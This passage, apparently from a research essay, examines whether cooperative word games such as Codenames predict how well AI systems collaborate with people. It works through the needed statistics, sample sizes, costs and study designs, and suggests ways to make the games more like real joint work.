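*r* = (*r*ᵍʷ − *r*ᵍᵃ × *r*ʷᵃ) / √[(1 − *r*ᵍᵃ²) × (1 − *r*ʷᵃ²)]

Suppose that game scores correlate .60 with the results of joint work, and that both correlate .75 with general ability. With general ability held constant, the partial correlation between game scores and joint work is (.60 − .5625) / .4375, or about .09, so the game would add almost nothing to a general benchmark. If both correlated only .50 with general ability, the partial correlation would be .47, and the game would add useful information.

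None of the studies discussed so far provides the numbers for this calculation. Li and colleagues had people and AI search for words together, but measured only game scores. The medical study and ChatBench measured joint work but didn't include a word game. Without results for the same systems in both settings, nobody can say whether a high score in Codenames or Wavelength predicts better work with people.

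### The missing study

A study that fills this gap would need many AI systems, because each system provides only one data point. ChatBench had two models, and a correlation between two points is always perfect or undefined. Researchers would need about 30 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of .50, and more once measurement error is included. If both the game and the work scores had a reliability of .80, meaning that 80% of the variation in each reflected real differences between systems, a true correlation of .50 would be measured as about .40, and the study would need nearly 50 systems. These would preferably come from many companies, since several versions of one model don't count as independent evidence.

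Each system would also need many human partners. Suppose that among equally able systems, the true success rate in joint work has a standard deviation of seven percentage points. If each session either succeeds or fails, about 200 sessions per system would give the required reliability, or 10,000 sessions for 50 systems. If each person worked once with each of four systems, the study would need 2,500 people, and half-hour sessions at $12 an hour would cost about $60,000 in pay. The word games would need separate players, so that one skilled person couldn't raise a system's score in both settings.

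The work should include tasks in which a misunderstanding is likely and costly, such as planning a trip for a family with conflicting wishes, fixing a program from a vague complaint or deciding what to do about a symptom. Researchers should record at least these outcomes:

- the quality of the result, as judged by experts who don't know which AI helped
- how long it took, including time spent correcting misunderstandings
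- how many of the AI's mistakes the person noticed
- how well people did on similar tasks without an AI

Researchers should fix the analysis in advance and compare the game with simpler predictors, including a general benchmark, a vocabulary test and the AI's results when it does the same tasks alone. The game should also predict results for AI systems whose data weren't used to fit the statistical model.

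A smaller experiment could test whether the skill a game trains helps in ordinary work. Researchers would train one copy of a model on a word game with people and another copy for equally long on something unrelated, then have new people use both copies for ordinary work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in successful sessions from 50% to 60%, they would need about 385 sessions with each copy. The training must not change general ability, which seems possible, since Hua and colleagues' training changed their two models' scores on a broad benchmark by only +0.2 and −0.8 points. The result would apply to only one model and one kind of training, but it would show cause and effect, which a correlation across 50 systems can't.

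Human studies are slow, and developers may release several new models before a study is finished. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of testing in response to this objection. Developers would screen every model by itself, use simulated partners while improving it, and save real participants for systems close to release or for new areas of use. A word game with human players would cost more than the first two levels but much less than a full trial of joint work. It could serve as an intermediate step if someone first shows that it predicts the trial's results.

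### Making the games more like work

Even a well-designed game might poorly predict how an AI does in real work with people, because it leaves out too much of what makes joint work difficult. Researchers could add some of these difficulties and still keep the game's simple scoring.

| What real work has | How a game could include it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The chance to ask questions | The guesser may ask a question, at the cost of a turn | Questions about things neither player has thought of |
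| Long tasks | The same pair plays for several days, and later boards depend on earlier clues | Large projects with many kinds of work |
| Unequal stakes | Only the person loses money for a wrong guess | Harm to someone's health or career |
| Unclear aims | The person chooses the targets and may change them during play | An answer key fixed in advance |

Letting the guesser ask questions is probably the best first change to the games, because it is easy to add and the evidence suggests that questions matter. In the medical conversations, seven of the 16 participants who began with partial information supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. The strongest models Wu and colleagues tested passed 88% of the tests that required them to find out what a teammate knew, while the open models passed only 30%. Ordinary Codenames would not show this difference. An AI guesser that hears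 "lake, 2" and can't decide between SWAN and PIANO has to guess, even though a good assistant would ask whether the clue-giver meant the ballet.

The user's ability to question the AI may also matter. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and its reasons but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The tasks and AI systems differed from ChatBench's, so conversation may not be the only reason for the contrast.

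Longer games are easy to run but expensive, and they need a way for early mistakes to affect later play. In most experiments, a pair that misunderstands a clue loses a turn, then starts afresh on the next board. In a programming project, the AI may build on a misunderstanding for hours before anyone notices. A game could imitate this by using the first round's guesses as clues in the second, so that a pair that never checks its early guesses would get further from the target each round.

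Money can make the stakes unequal, but only to a degree. A participant who might lose two dollars will probably check an AI's suggestion more carefully than one with nothing to lose, but not as carefully as someone deciding whether to take a child to hospital.

Unclear aims are the hardest part of real work to include in a game. Someone who asks an AI to make an invitation "a bit warmer" may not know what they want until they have seen two versions they dislike. A game could let people choose words for a party they are planning and change their minds as the AI makes suggestions. But then only the person could judge whether the AI had succeeded, so researchers would again need ratings, which word games avoid by using fixed targets.
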